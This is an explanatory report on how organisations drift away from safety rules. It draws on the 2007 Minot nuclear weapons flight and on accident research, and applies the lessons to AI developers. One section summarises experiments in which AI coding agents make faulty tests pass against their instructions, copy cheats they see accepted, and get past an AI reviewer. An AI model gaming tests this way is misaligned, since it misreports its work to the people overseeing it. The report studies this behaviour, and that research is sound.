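# Safety drift at AI developers: lessons from the decline of US nuclear weapons handling

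## What safety drift is, and why nuclear handling is compared with AI development

On 30 August 2007, a US Air Force B-52 bomber took off from Minot, a base in North Dakota, and mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana. The crew thought none of the twelve missiles under the wings carried a warhead. Nobody noticed the weapons were missing for 36 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). In its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, traced the error to failings that had built up over more than a decade while the Air Force was busy with other work.

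That history raises the question of whether an organization can lose its safety discipline without deciding to, because its attention has gone elsewhere. Accident researchers have asked this about the space shuttle program, oil rigs and hospitals, and some now ask it about the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### The basic terms

In safety drift, daily practice gradually moves away from safety rules through small steps that each seem reasonable, without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Crews at Minot, for instance, once used orange cones and several placards to mark missiles that carried no warheads, but by 2007 they were using one sheet of paper.

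The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, described one way this happens, which she called the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad follows, and they come to treat the departure as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), a paper that applies her idea to AI companies, says the process "does not require villains". Drift also covers cases where nobody remembers the standard because the people who knew it have retired or changed jobs.

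Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people treat safety rules when nobody is checking. The *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of the NRC, the US regulator of civilian nuclear power, centers its definition on a commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". *Traits of a positive safety culture*, from the trade magazine ISHN, lists production, schedule and cost as the usual competing goals. An organization's safety culture is therefore easier to see when a deadline is close than in a quiet month.

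Level of focus is the rank of the most senior person whose main daily work is the safety-critical mission. The Defense Science Board used it to compare 1990 with 2007. On the Air Force headquarters staff, that person was a two-star general in 1990 and a colonel in 2007. The Chief of Staff doesn't count, however much he cares about nuclear weapons, because he spends most of his day on other things. The measure is crude, but anyone with an accurate organization chart and some knowledge of how people spend their time can check it.

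### What drift is not

Sometimes the people in charge relax a rule openly, knowing what they are giving up. But *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, found that national leaders had never stated or implied that they would tolerate less than the "zero-defects" standard for nuclear weapons. At a lower level, the command responsible for the bombers stopped inspecting their readiness for nuclear war for three years in the 1990s. That was plainly a decision, though perhaps nobody thought of it as accepting more risk. The disappearance of the ban on storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together looks more like pure drift. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) found that the ban was in force until at least 1992 and had gone by 2007, with no record of when the policy changed.

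A shortage of money can produce the same symptoms as drift, such as skipped checks, unfilled posts and worn-out equipment. Money clearly played a part in the Air Force's problems. James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary who chaired the task force, blamed "both inattention and conscious budget decisions", and his group estimated that the budget category for strategic forces fell by roughly 65 percent after inflation between 1990 and 2007. The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review* (2008) repeatedly found tension between the demand for perfection and tight resources.

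But tight budgets don't fully explain the decline. The land-based missile wings had them too, and the Defense Science Board found those wings still tightly focused on their nuclear mission in 2007. Unlike the bomber wings, they had no other mission. This suggests that attention mattered separately from money, but it doesn't show how much, since it is only one comparison and the missile force later had serious problems of its own.

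Another explanation is individual carelessness, which people usually blame first after an accident. Major General Douglas Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, blamed "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership" and identified people whom the Air Force might discipline. People did skip checks, but their failures were almost certainly related. Four different groups should have verified the missiles before takeoff. If each group skipped its check one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in a hundred million moves.

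One fairly innocent explanation is that everybody believed the missiles were inert. The Defense Science Board found this inadequate, because the same checklist applied whatever the missile carried. Its members also talked to other crews and found widespread confusion about the procedure. Some people did not think that "verifying" a payload required looking at it. Disciplining the first crew won't fix much if a different crew would have made the same mistake.

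### The nuclear force and the inquiries

The United States keeps its strategic nuclear weapons on submarines, which the Navy runs, and on bombers and land-based missiles, which the Air Force runs. During the Cold War, a single Air Force organization, Strategic Air Command, ran both the bombers and the missiles. The Air Force abolished it in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its bombers, missiles and tanker aircraft ended up in three commands, none of which had nuclear weapons as its main mission.

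The bombers went to Air Combat Command, whose culture centered on fighter aircraft and conventional war. The B-52s then flew many conventional missions in the Balkans, Afghanistan and Iraq. By 2007, B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically told the Defense Science Board that nuclear duties took between 5 and 20 percent of their time.

Nuclear surety is the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. In a Nuclear Surety Inspection, Air Force inspectors check whether a unit follows the rules for handling the weapons. In a Nuclear Operational Readiness Inspection, they check whether the unit can carry out its full nuclear mission under realistic time pressure. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is outside the Air Force, conducts independent inspections called Defense Nuclear Surety Inspections.

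The 2007 flight set off a long run of inquiries. So did the discovery in March 2008 that the US had sent Taiwan sensitive parts of nuclear missiles in place of helicopter batteries. The main ones, in order:

- September 2007: the commander's investigation. The head of Air Combat Command ordered it and Raaberg carried it out, so the command was examining its own bomb wings. Two representatives of the Pentagon's inspector general watched from mid-September.
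- February 2008: the U.S. Air Force published its Blue Ribbon Review. The service's Chief of Staff appointed Major General Polly Peyer to lead it, and a team of 30 interviewed 822 people. It was an internal review, with some Navy participation.
- February 2008: the Defense Science Board reported on the flight. The Pentagon's acquisition chief and the head of US Strategic Command, the joint command for nuclear forces, had asked for the study. The Board sits outside the Air Force, but its chairman for this work, retired general Larry Welch, had led both the Air Force and Strategic Air Command.
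- May 2008: Admiral Kirkland Donald reported on the Taiwan shipment. Defense secretary Robert Gates had lost confidence in the Air Force's ability to assess itself, as Spencer and colleagues recount, and so chose a Navy man. Donald was independent of the Air Force though not of the military.
- September and December 2008: Schlesinger's task force reported, first on the Air Force and then on the whole Defense Department. Gates appointed it in June, and he also fired the Air Force's top civilian and top general that year, as the Arms Control Association's *Report Urges Changes in Air Force Nuke Operations* records. Only two of its eight members were retired officers.
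- October 2008: the Air Force issued its own reform plan, the U.S. Air Force's *Reinvigorating the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2008). In the same month Welch's panel finished the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (2008), part of a series of studies that it had begun before the flight.
- April 2011: Welch's panel checked on progress in the Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011). The Secretary of the Air Force was one of the two officials who requested it. The panel returned to the subject in the Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*.
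- January 2012: Spencer and colleagues published their study at Air University, an Air Force institution, after more than 100 interviews. Air Force headquarters paid for it, though the findings hardly flatter the service.
- 2014: defense secretary Chuck Hagel announced the results of an internal and an external review after new lapses and reports of poor morale, as described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Releases Nuclear Reviews* (2014). A Pentagon official and two serving military leaders ran the internal one. Welch and a retired Navy commander led the external one, the *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, for the Department of Defense (2014).

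These inquiries agree on much, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Welch led the first outside review, its follow-ups and the external review of 2014, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit*, so those reports do not independently confirm one another. Many of the investigators had also spent much of their careers around nuclear weapons, which may have inclined them to find that the nuclear mission deserves more generals and more money.

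People inside the Air Force wrote the Blue Ribbon Review, and they had an interest in defending the service. They called its nuclear surety "sound" but also concluded that its focus on the nuclear mission had diminished since 1991. That admission is better evidence than the same criticism from another outside panel would be.

### AI developers and what competes for their attention

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer may have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. When it releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The framework roughly corresponds to the Air Force's handling rules. The system card is a little like an inspection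 report, except that the developer writes it itself.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before or without public release. It matters because the model can be writing code and running experiments while outsiders have no system card for it and may not know it exists.

Several newer missions compete for the time of the people who run AI companies. Companies benefit from releasing consumer products frequently. A stock market listing brings shareholders who watch revenue every quarter. Government contracts bring powerful customers with their own demands, and sometimes secrecy. Automated AI research, in which models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, could shorten the time between models and leave less time to test each one. Companies have decent reasons to pursue each of these missions, just as the Air Force had decent reasons to send B-52s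 to conventional wars.

Safety drift may occur in organizations as different as a bomber wing and a software company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* cites a systematic review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every industry. That is a good reason to look for drift at AI developers, but it isn't evidence that they have drifted, since none of the studies came from their industry.

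The comparison could mislead because the two cases differ in what gets neglected. The Air Force stopped paying attention to the weapons themselves. AI developers think about their models all day, because the models are the product, but they might neglect the tests, the monitoring, and the controls on who can use what. When level of focus is applied to AI developers, the relevant person is therefore the most senior one whose main daily work is safety. A chief executive who worries sincerely about AI risk but spends the day on products and fundraising is in the same position as the Air Force's Chief of Staff.

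The starting points differ too. The Defense Science Board judged that the nuclear force had performed as competently as it needed to for decades. That judgment may be slightly too favorable (Spencer and colleagues mention a bomber that crashed into a weapons storage area in Britain in 1956), but the old standard was real and people remembered it. AI developers have no comparable past. Some of their safety practices may always have been weak, in which case they have not eroded.

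### What would count as the same kind of erosion

To show that an AI developer has gone the way of the Air Force's bomber units, the evidence should establish four things:

1. The developer had a standard at some known date. This could be a written rule, a public commitment or a settled practice.
2. Daily practice moved away from it more than once, in steps small enough to pass without much argument.
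3. Nobody answerable for the overall risk decided to accept more of it. At the B-52 bases, handling procedures had changed without adequate review above the level of the wing.
4. Attention moved elsewhere over the same period. Level of focus fell, or staff and time went to one of the competing missions.

Safety drift does not have to cause harm. Nobody was hurt in the 2007 flight, but the Defense Science Board still treated it as a warning of something much worse.

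Many worrying events would not count as drift under this test. A developer that publicly rewrites its safety framework, gives its reasons and accepts a higher risk has made an open decision. That decision may be terrible, possibly worse than drift, but the remedy is to argue with the people who made it or constrain them by law, and better inspections would do little. A safety team that is refused computing power has lost a budget dispute. One rushed test or angry resignation could be a sign of drift, or it could mean little. Shorter testing is not erosion if better tools do the same job faster. Some evidence would count against drift, such as a developer repeatedly holding back a valuable release because the required tests weren't finished.

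A series of openly made decisions is harder to classify. Schlesinger's task force found that many of the Air Force's changes were independent actions that seemed unremarkable at the time, and the damage came from their combined effect. An AI developer could likewise revise its framework several times, with a sensible explanation each time, and never ask how far the latest version is from the first. That should count as the same kind of erosion unless someone with authority assessed the total change and decided to go ahead.

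The test will be harder to apply to AI companies than it was to the Air Force. Raaberg had a commander's authority behind him, interviewed more than 70 witnesses and went through the maintenance logs. Outsiders who study an AI developer mostly have what the company publishes and what its staff choose to tell them. They can spot a change in a written rule or a job title much more easily than a change in what people do day to day.

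## Theories and experiments on how safety rules lose their hold

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how people can stop following a rule that everyone accepts. Most of the well-known ones come from studies of accidents, and one comes from research on business strategy. They overlap a good deal but differ on what starts the process, and therefore on where to look for it.

### Vaughan: accepted damage on the space shuttle

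Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas should never have reached them, but NASA kept flying the shuttle after it did so on some flights and eroded the rubber. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct.

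In *System Effects*, Vaughan compared that accident with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and explained why the erosion didn't alarm the engineers. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the fixes were modest, such as the heat-resistant putty mentioned in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Other signals were weak, because the worst incidents happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them again. Eventually erosion became so common that the machine seemed to be working as predicted when it occurred.

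Two features of NASA kept anyone from breaking the pattern. One was what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which cost and schedule had become part of engineering standards. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study at length an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The other was "structural secrecy". Senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their analysis, so they ratified the previous judgment at each review, even though nobody was hiding the erosion. NASA's own safety staff relied on the agency for money and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel had more independence but inspected only occasionally.

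The engineers and managers Vaughan studied mostly followed NASA's procedures, unlike a crew that skips a checklist. They changed their view of acceptable damage through formal reviews.

The shuttle's 24 flights without disaster before the loss of *Challenger* were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. A vehicle with a 1-in-25 chance of being destroyed on each flight would still survive its first 24 flights more than a third of the time.

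NASA lost *Columbia* after growing used to foam breaking off and striking the shuttle. The agency had by then spent 17 years under reforms meant to prevent another accident like *Challenger*. The commission that investigated *Challenger* had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety units still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Other reforms took effect but did not last. Vaughan says organizations often forget after an accident, but she also blames budget decisions by the White House and Congress.

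### Rasmussen: pressure from two sides

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, focused more on the pressures that push people than on how they interpret warnings. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: beyond one, the company goes broke; beyond another, the workload becomes intolerable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

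Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures push work toward the safety boundary. Within these three limits, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Because the pressures are steady, these variations eventually bring work to the safety boundary.

People often can't see how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems have several layers of defense. If one group skips a check, another group probably catches the error, and nothing happens. The danger of skipping a check therefore depends on whether the other groups are doing theirs. If each of the four groups at Minot had come to rely on the others and independently skipped half its checks, all four would have skipped their checks on the same move about once in sixteen moves.

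Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation had each made sensible savings, and none of them could see how the savings combined. Rasmussen thought preventing the final error would have helped little, because some other error would probably have triggered the accident later.

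He doubted two popular remedies. A safety campaign counteracts the other pressures, but only while someone keeps it going. Wider safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it.

Rasmussen also observed that almost nobody follows instructions exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by "working according to rules". After any accident, investigators will easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. A gap between the manual and daily practice is therefore poor evidence of danger unless it affects a check that the other defenses depend on.

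### Snook: rules written for a bad day

In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, treats the shootdown as a failure of control at several levels of the organization. Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, wrote the best-known study of it and called the cause practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

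Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, an undergraduate thesis, sets out Snook's cycle:

1. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends heavily on the others. They include too much, since nobody wants the blame for a lax rule.
2. Units follow the rules through ordinary days that don't require them, and much of the effort looks wasted.
3. Each unit trims the procedure to fit its own job. This works well, and every day without an incident reinforces the new habit.
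4. A rare event makes the units depend on one another again. Each assumes that the others are following the original rules, even though it has stopped doing so itself.

Organizations tend to respond to the accident by adding rules, which widens the gap between what the rules require and what people do, and the cycle starts again. This account is persuasive, but Bisbey found that direct empirical research on practical drift was lacking and that knowledge of it came from accident investigations.

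### Ocasio: what reaches a leader's desk

William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) tries to explain why firms respond to some problems and ignore others. The paper is about companies in general, not safety. Ocasio argues that people act on the issues they are paying attention to, and that concentrating on one issue makes them less likely to notice others. He also argues that what they pay attention to depends more on their situation than on their character, and that the organization largely creates that situation through its rules, positions, resources and relationships.

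For the middle step, Ocasio relied on field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who found that people littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. People also littered less after watching someone drop litter in a clean place, apparently because this reminded them of the norm against littering.

Inside a firm, the equivalents are what Ocasio calls channels, such as meetings, reports and budget requests. A committee that meets in a factory is more likely to discuss production problems than one that meets at headquarters. A meeting's agenda and length also determine which issues get any time. So if a firm drops a regular report or abolishes a post, its leaders can stop thinking about a subject without anyone deciding that it matters less. Level of focus measures one part of this.

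The theory's breadth is a weakness, because almost any failure looks like a failure of attention afterwards. Testing the theory fairly requires records from before the failure, such as agendas, organization charts and calendars.

### What would distinguish the theories

In all four accounts, drift can happen without budget cuts, so finding it in a rich organization would do little to show which is right. The accounts differ on when drift should appear and what evidence it should leave.

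| Account | When drift should be worst | Traces the other accounts do not lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | After a run of successes despite known anomalies | Signed reviews, each relying on the last one's acceptance |
| Rasmussen | When cost or workload pressure rises | Several defenses thinning at once in departments that don't see one another's work |
| Snook | In long quiet periods, even with enough money and staff | An unchanged rulebook, with different local habits in each unit |
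| Ocasio | After posts, meetings or reports change, even if budgets grow | Neglect that follows a reorganization while the people and rules stay the same |

These expectations are inferences from the theories, and a real case may fit several of them. The Air Force's missile wings kept their focus in 2007 despite tight budgets, which fits Ocasio's theory better than an explanation based on money alone. More money would relieve some of the pressure Rasmussen describes, but it wouldn't restore a channel that has disappeared or shorten a rulebook that nobody can use.

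### Whether discipline can last

An older dispute is about whether any organization can keep this up indefinitely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people behave, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and the effects spread too fast for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. On this view, drift makes accidents more likely, but a system can fail without it.

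Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley instead studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. These became known as high-reliability organizations. The researchers attributed this record to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let the person who knew most decide in an emergency.

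The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US nuclear force during the Cold War. The force had strict discipline and generous resources, which should have favored the optimists. But Sagan found a series of close calls and false warnings, some of them during the Cuban missile crisis. He also found that the organizations involved had strong reasons to play down their mistakes. He largely sided with Perrow. The Defense Science Board later praised the same force for decades of competence. Both descriptions could be true, because the force had many close calls but never an accidental nuclear explosion.

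Neither a long safe record nor a single accident would settle the dispute, because Perrow didn't say when the accident would happen, and the Berkeley group described how some organizations stayed safe without promising that it would last. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a more recent study of air traffic control, found a gap between theory and practice in one of the field's original examples.

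The two camps are closer on drift than they first appear. The conditions the Berkeley group described are expensive and need leaders' constant attention, so even an optimist should expect trouble when leaders turn to other things. The camps differ more over repair. An optimist would expect a determined organization to recover its discipline and keep it, while Sagan's findings suggest that new checks may breed complacency and that leaders will again have trouble getting bad news from below. Whether the Air Force's repairs after 2007 have lasted is therefore evidence in this dispute.

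### Near misses in the laboratory

Vaughan's account depends on people feeling safer after they take a risk and nothing goes wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this directly in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first study, students and people who worked for NASA judged a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed from both.

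In their next experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants received data on how often equipment failed and then chose between a safer and a riskier option. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People in that group felt that the risk was lower and were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Surviving a near miss can be a good reason to lower an estimate of risk if the estimate was a guess, but it is a much weaker reason if people already have the failure statistics. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguished the calculated risk from the risk people felt, and considered whether rational updating could explain the results. They attributed the riskier choices to the change in felt risk.

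### Copied cheating among AI agents

AI developers now use AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, for much of their own coding and research. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents pick up rule-breaking from one another. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running on a single OpenAI model.

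Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In the team versions, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the system. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

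Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In the main team experiment, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Copying explains only part of the cheating. In the same experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. The agents' rule conflicted with their measure of success, and many followed the measure. This looks more like Vaughan's culture of production than the influence of teammates.

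Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. An honest teammate's warning worked much better if it came before acceptance. After a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20 percent cheated, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted one.

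Vaid's main explanation is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and agents can learn the method even from a rejected cheat. Both effects probably contributed.

Cheating could also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. After three more rounds, 30 percent of agents cheated in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

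The evidence that the habit lasts is weaker. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

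Results also differed by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another.

### From short experiments to slow decline

The accident studies cover years of real work, but the researchers chose their cases because something had gone wrong. The studies therefore provide little evidence about organizations that took the same shortcuts and never had an accident, or that noticed the problem and stopped. Experiments avoid this selection problem by assigning people or agents to conditions and changing one thing at a time. They provide good evidence that near misses can make people bolder and that an accepted violation can make AI agents break a rule.

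These experiments can't show how often either effect leads to a decade of decline. Dillon and Tinsley's participants had no inspectors to face and no colleagues who remembered the old standard, which probably makes drift look easier than it is. Their careers didn't depend on meeting a deadline, which makes drift look harder. People and agents also aren't interchangeable. Cialdini's subjects behaved better after seeing one person break a norm in a clean place, whereas after one cheat was accepted, most of Vaid's agents copied it.

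Slow drift also needs a way to pass from one generation of workers to the next. In a bomber wing, newcomers learn the shortcut from experienced crews and may never see the original procedure. Vaid's agents had no close equivalent, because their underlying models never changed and a new agent inherited only notes. At an AI developer, shortcuts might be passed on through shared code, a common memory or training data drawn from accepted work. It is not yet known whether a cheat that enters in one of these ways has a lasting effect.

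## The investigation of the 2007 nuclear weapons flight

In the summer of 2007, B-52s were carrying Advanced Cruise Missiles from Minot to Barksdale as the Air Force retired them. Crews at Minot first replaced each nuclear warhead with an inert payload. The Air Force calls such a flight a tactical ferry. According to Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the missiles went by air because this would take eight months instead of 24 and save $1.6 million.

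A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without. To tell them apart, someone has to shine a flashlight into a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. Each rack, called a pylon, holds six missiles, and a B-52 carries one pylon under each wing. For every flight, staff at Minot therefore had to choose two pylons, remove twelve warheads and make sure the same two pylons reached the aircraft.

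### How the wrong pylon got onto the schedule

Pylon G2203 was originally one of the two due to fly on 30 August. In mid-August a maintenance supervisor apparently swapped it for another pylon, whose parts would reach their expiration dates sooner. The change was sensible, but nobody documented or formally approved it. Workers removed the warheads from the substitute and left those in G2203 in place.

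Officers in the munitions squadron signed an official weekly schedule, but supervisors worked from slides that a very junior airman prepared. They brought blank notebooks to meetings and copied down what they needed. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) explains that this avoided the complexity of the official schedule and possible problems with classified information. Schedulers entered the swap in a detailed list of jobs but not on the slides.

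On 22 August the slides for the following week still listed G2203, and an officer signed the cover page. The next day supervisors rushed through their planning meeting to finish before a power outage. One of them wrote down G2203 and later copied it onto a whiteboard in the handling shop.

The accounts differ on which documents were wrong. The Defense Science Board found that the movement plan included the swap, while the documents for daily work did not. Raaberg states in one place that the wing's printed schedule listed G2203 for the flight, and in another that it listed the substitute. If it listed the substitute, anyone who used the schedule could have caught the mistake, but if it listed G2203, the crew was following the official schedule when it collected G2203.

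### The checks on 29 and 30 August

On the morning of 29 August, a handling team took the other pylon, which really was inert, out of its storage building. At 8:49 they opened the building that held G2203 and four other pylons. The rules required them to check every missile inside first, which the Defense Science Board said should take about 45 minutes. The team towed G2203 out after about 22 minutes. The sergeant who said he was in charge told Raaberg that he had asked two colleagues to check it. One of them, who was new to the job, said that nobody had asked him and that he had never done such a check.

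The inert pylon had a paper sign on each side saying that it was a ferry load. G2203 had no signs, and nobody reacted. Raaberg called this baffling. It may be less so because the signs marked the harmless missiles, which meant the only visible warning of a live pylon was the lack of signs.

Only the chief of the maintenance bay objected. When the deputy head of the handling shop phoned her, she told him that G2203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. He promised to get back to her. He couldn't find G2203 on a schedule on a shared drive, so he called the team at the storage building, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that G2203 was on the whiteboard. He found it there and on another schedule, decided the move was correct and never called the chief back. The whiteboard entry came from the faulty slides, and the other schedule may well have contained the same error.

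The control center that authorized weapons movements had software listing G2203 as nuclear. The controller on duty gave permission without looking it up.

The Defense Science Board counted three more checks that should have caught the mistake:

- The tow crew should have confirmed the payload before connecting the trailer. The driver who took the inert pylon admitted skipping this step because he was sure he had a ferry load.
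- The aircraft's crew chief accepted the missiles without looking at the payloads. The Board treated this as a failure to follow procedure. Spencer and colleagues found that he had no training in nuclear weapons and that no technical order required him to check on what everyone took to be a non-nuclear mission.
- The B-52's radar navigator should have looked at all twelve missiles before takeoff, but looked at one, on the inert pylon.

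Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell acknowledged at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the flight (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008) that the bomber had stood at Minot without the extra guards that an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons should have. It then flew about 1,400 miles. The crew never applied electrical power to the missiles and could not have armed or launched them, but in an emergency the crew could have dropped the missiles without knowing that they were nuclear. The Air Force later told senators that the chance of an aircraft accident releasing plutonium through crushing or puncture was "very small, albeit not zero".

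The bomber stood on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a handling crew came to take the missiles to storage. The crew looked through the windows, as their checklist required, and found the warheads. They presumably expected inert missiles too, so while this shared belief made it easier to skip a check, it didn't prevent people from following the rule.

### How the safeguards had weakened

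Raaberg told the senators that about 25 people had failed to carry out a duty. Most of their shortcuts were in use before the flight. The table draws on the Defense Science Board, Raaberg, and Spencer and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Rule | Practice by 2007 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage check | Check every missile in the building before other work begins | Crews connected the tow vehicle during the check | To save time |
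| Markings | Make inert missiles readily identifiable; crews once used cones and several placards | Paper signs, with no consistent placement | No directive specified the markings |
| Custody record | Formerly, match serial numbers and sign at every handover | No signatures for bomber weapons | These weapons moved only within the base, for exercises |
| Tow crew's check | Confirm the payload before connecting the trailer | Drivers relied on the storage check | It apparently seemed redundant |
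| Control center | Confirm a pylon's status before allowing it to move | Controllers gave permission without looking | Their supervisor had not trained them to do it |
| Loading | Formerly, the load crew did a full status check | The checklist no longer included it | Unknown |
| Aircrew's check | Look at every missile on both pylons | Some crews looked at only a few | Gaps in training |

It made some sense to drop signed handovers for bomber weapons but keep them for the warheads of land-based missiles, which leave the base by road. But signing also required each crew to compare serial numbers, and nothing replaced that check. The change in the loading checklist is more worrying, because Spencer and colleagues could not establish when in the previous ten years it had happened or whether headquarters knew about it.

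Several protections, including the custody signatures and the load crew's check, had been removed from the written rules. A crew that followed every instruction in 2007 would still have had fewer protections than earlier crews, so telling people to respect the rules would not have restored the missing ones.

The aircrew's shortcut came from a gap in training. Instructors at the B-52 school had cut back nuclear training to make room for conventional missions, believing that crews learned the nuclear work after graduating. The squadrons assumed the school had taught navigators to check each weapon. Some pilots and navigators thought the checklist called for a full inspection, others a spot check, and many told Raaberg "It depends." The navigator on the flight claimed to have been trained to do only a spot check, but most witnesses said that even a spot check should have included both pylons.

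The word "verify" was similarly ambiguous. Someone who had learned the job by looking through the windows would know what it meant, but a newcomer could reasonably think that checking a schedule or asking a colleague was enough. Raaberg recommended that checklists state exactly how to verify each item.

Sources also conflict on whether storing nuclear and inert missiles together broke with earlier practice. Spencer and colleagues described an old ban on it, but Raaberg wrote that Strategic Air Command had regularly mixed the missiles when preparing for tests, training and ferry flights. There may have been a ban with exceptions, but the disagreement weakens this as an example of drift.

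Headquarters was focused on other missions and had not properly reviewed many of the changes. Inspectors had run only limited tests and had not detected them.

### Why several checks could fail together

Suppose, purely for illustration, that four groups check the missiles and each skips its check 10 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. All four would skip their checks on the same move once in 10,000 moves (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

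Now suppose that everyone believes the missiles are inert, and each group therefore skips its check 90 percent of the time. All four groups would then skip their checks on about 66 percent of moves (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Adding a fifth group with the same belief would reduce that only to 59 percent.

Crews on ferry flights were usually right to believe that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads, so skipping a check did no harm. They had little reason to notice that their protection now depended almost entirely on the schedule. One member of Barksdale's operations staff described the job to Raaberg as "only ferrying 'carcasses' from point A to point B".

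A different kind of check would help more than having another person check the same paperwork. Raaberg suggested a radiation check on every missile leaving the storage area. In the example, if that check failed 10 percent of the time regardless of what people believed, the combined failure rate would fall from 66 percent to less than 7 percent. People would have to use the detector even when they were sure there was nothing to find, so a fixed detector at the gate would probably work better than a handheld one.

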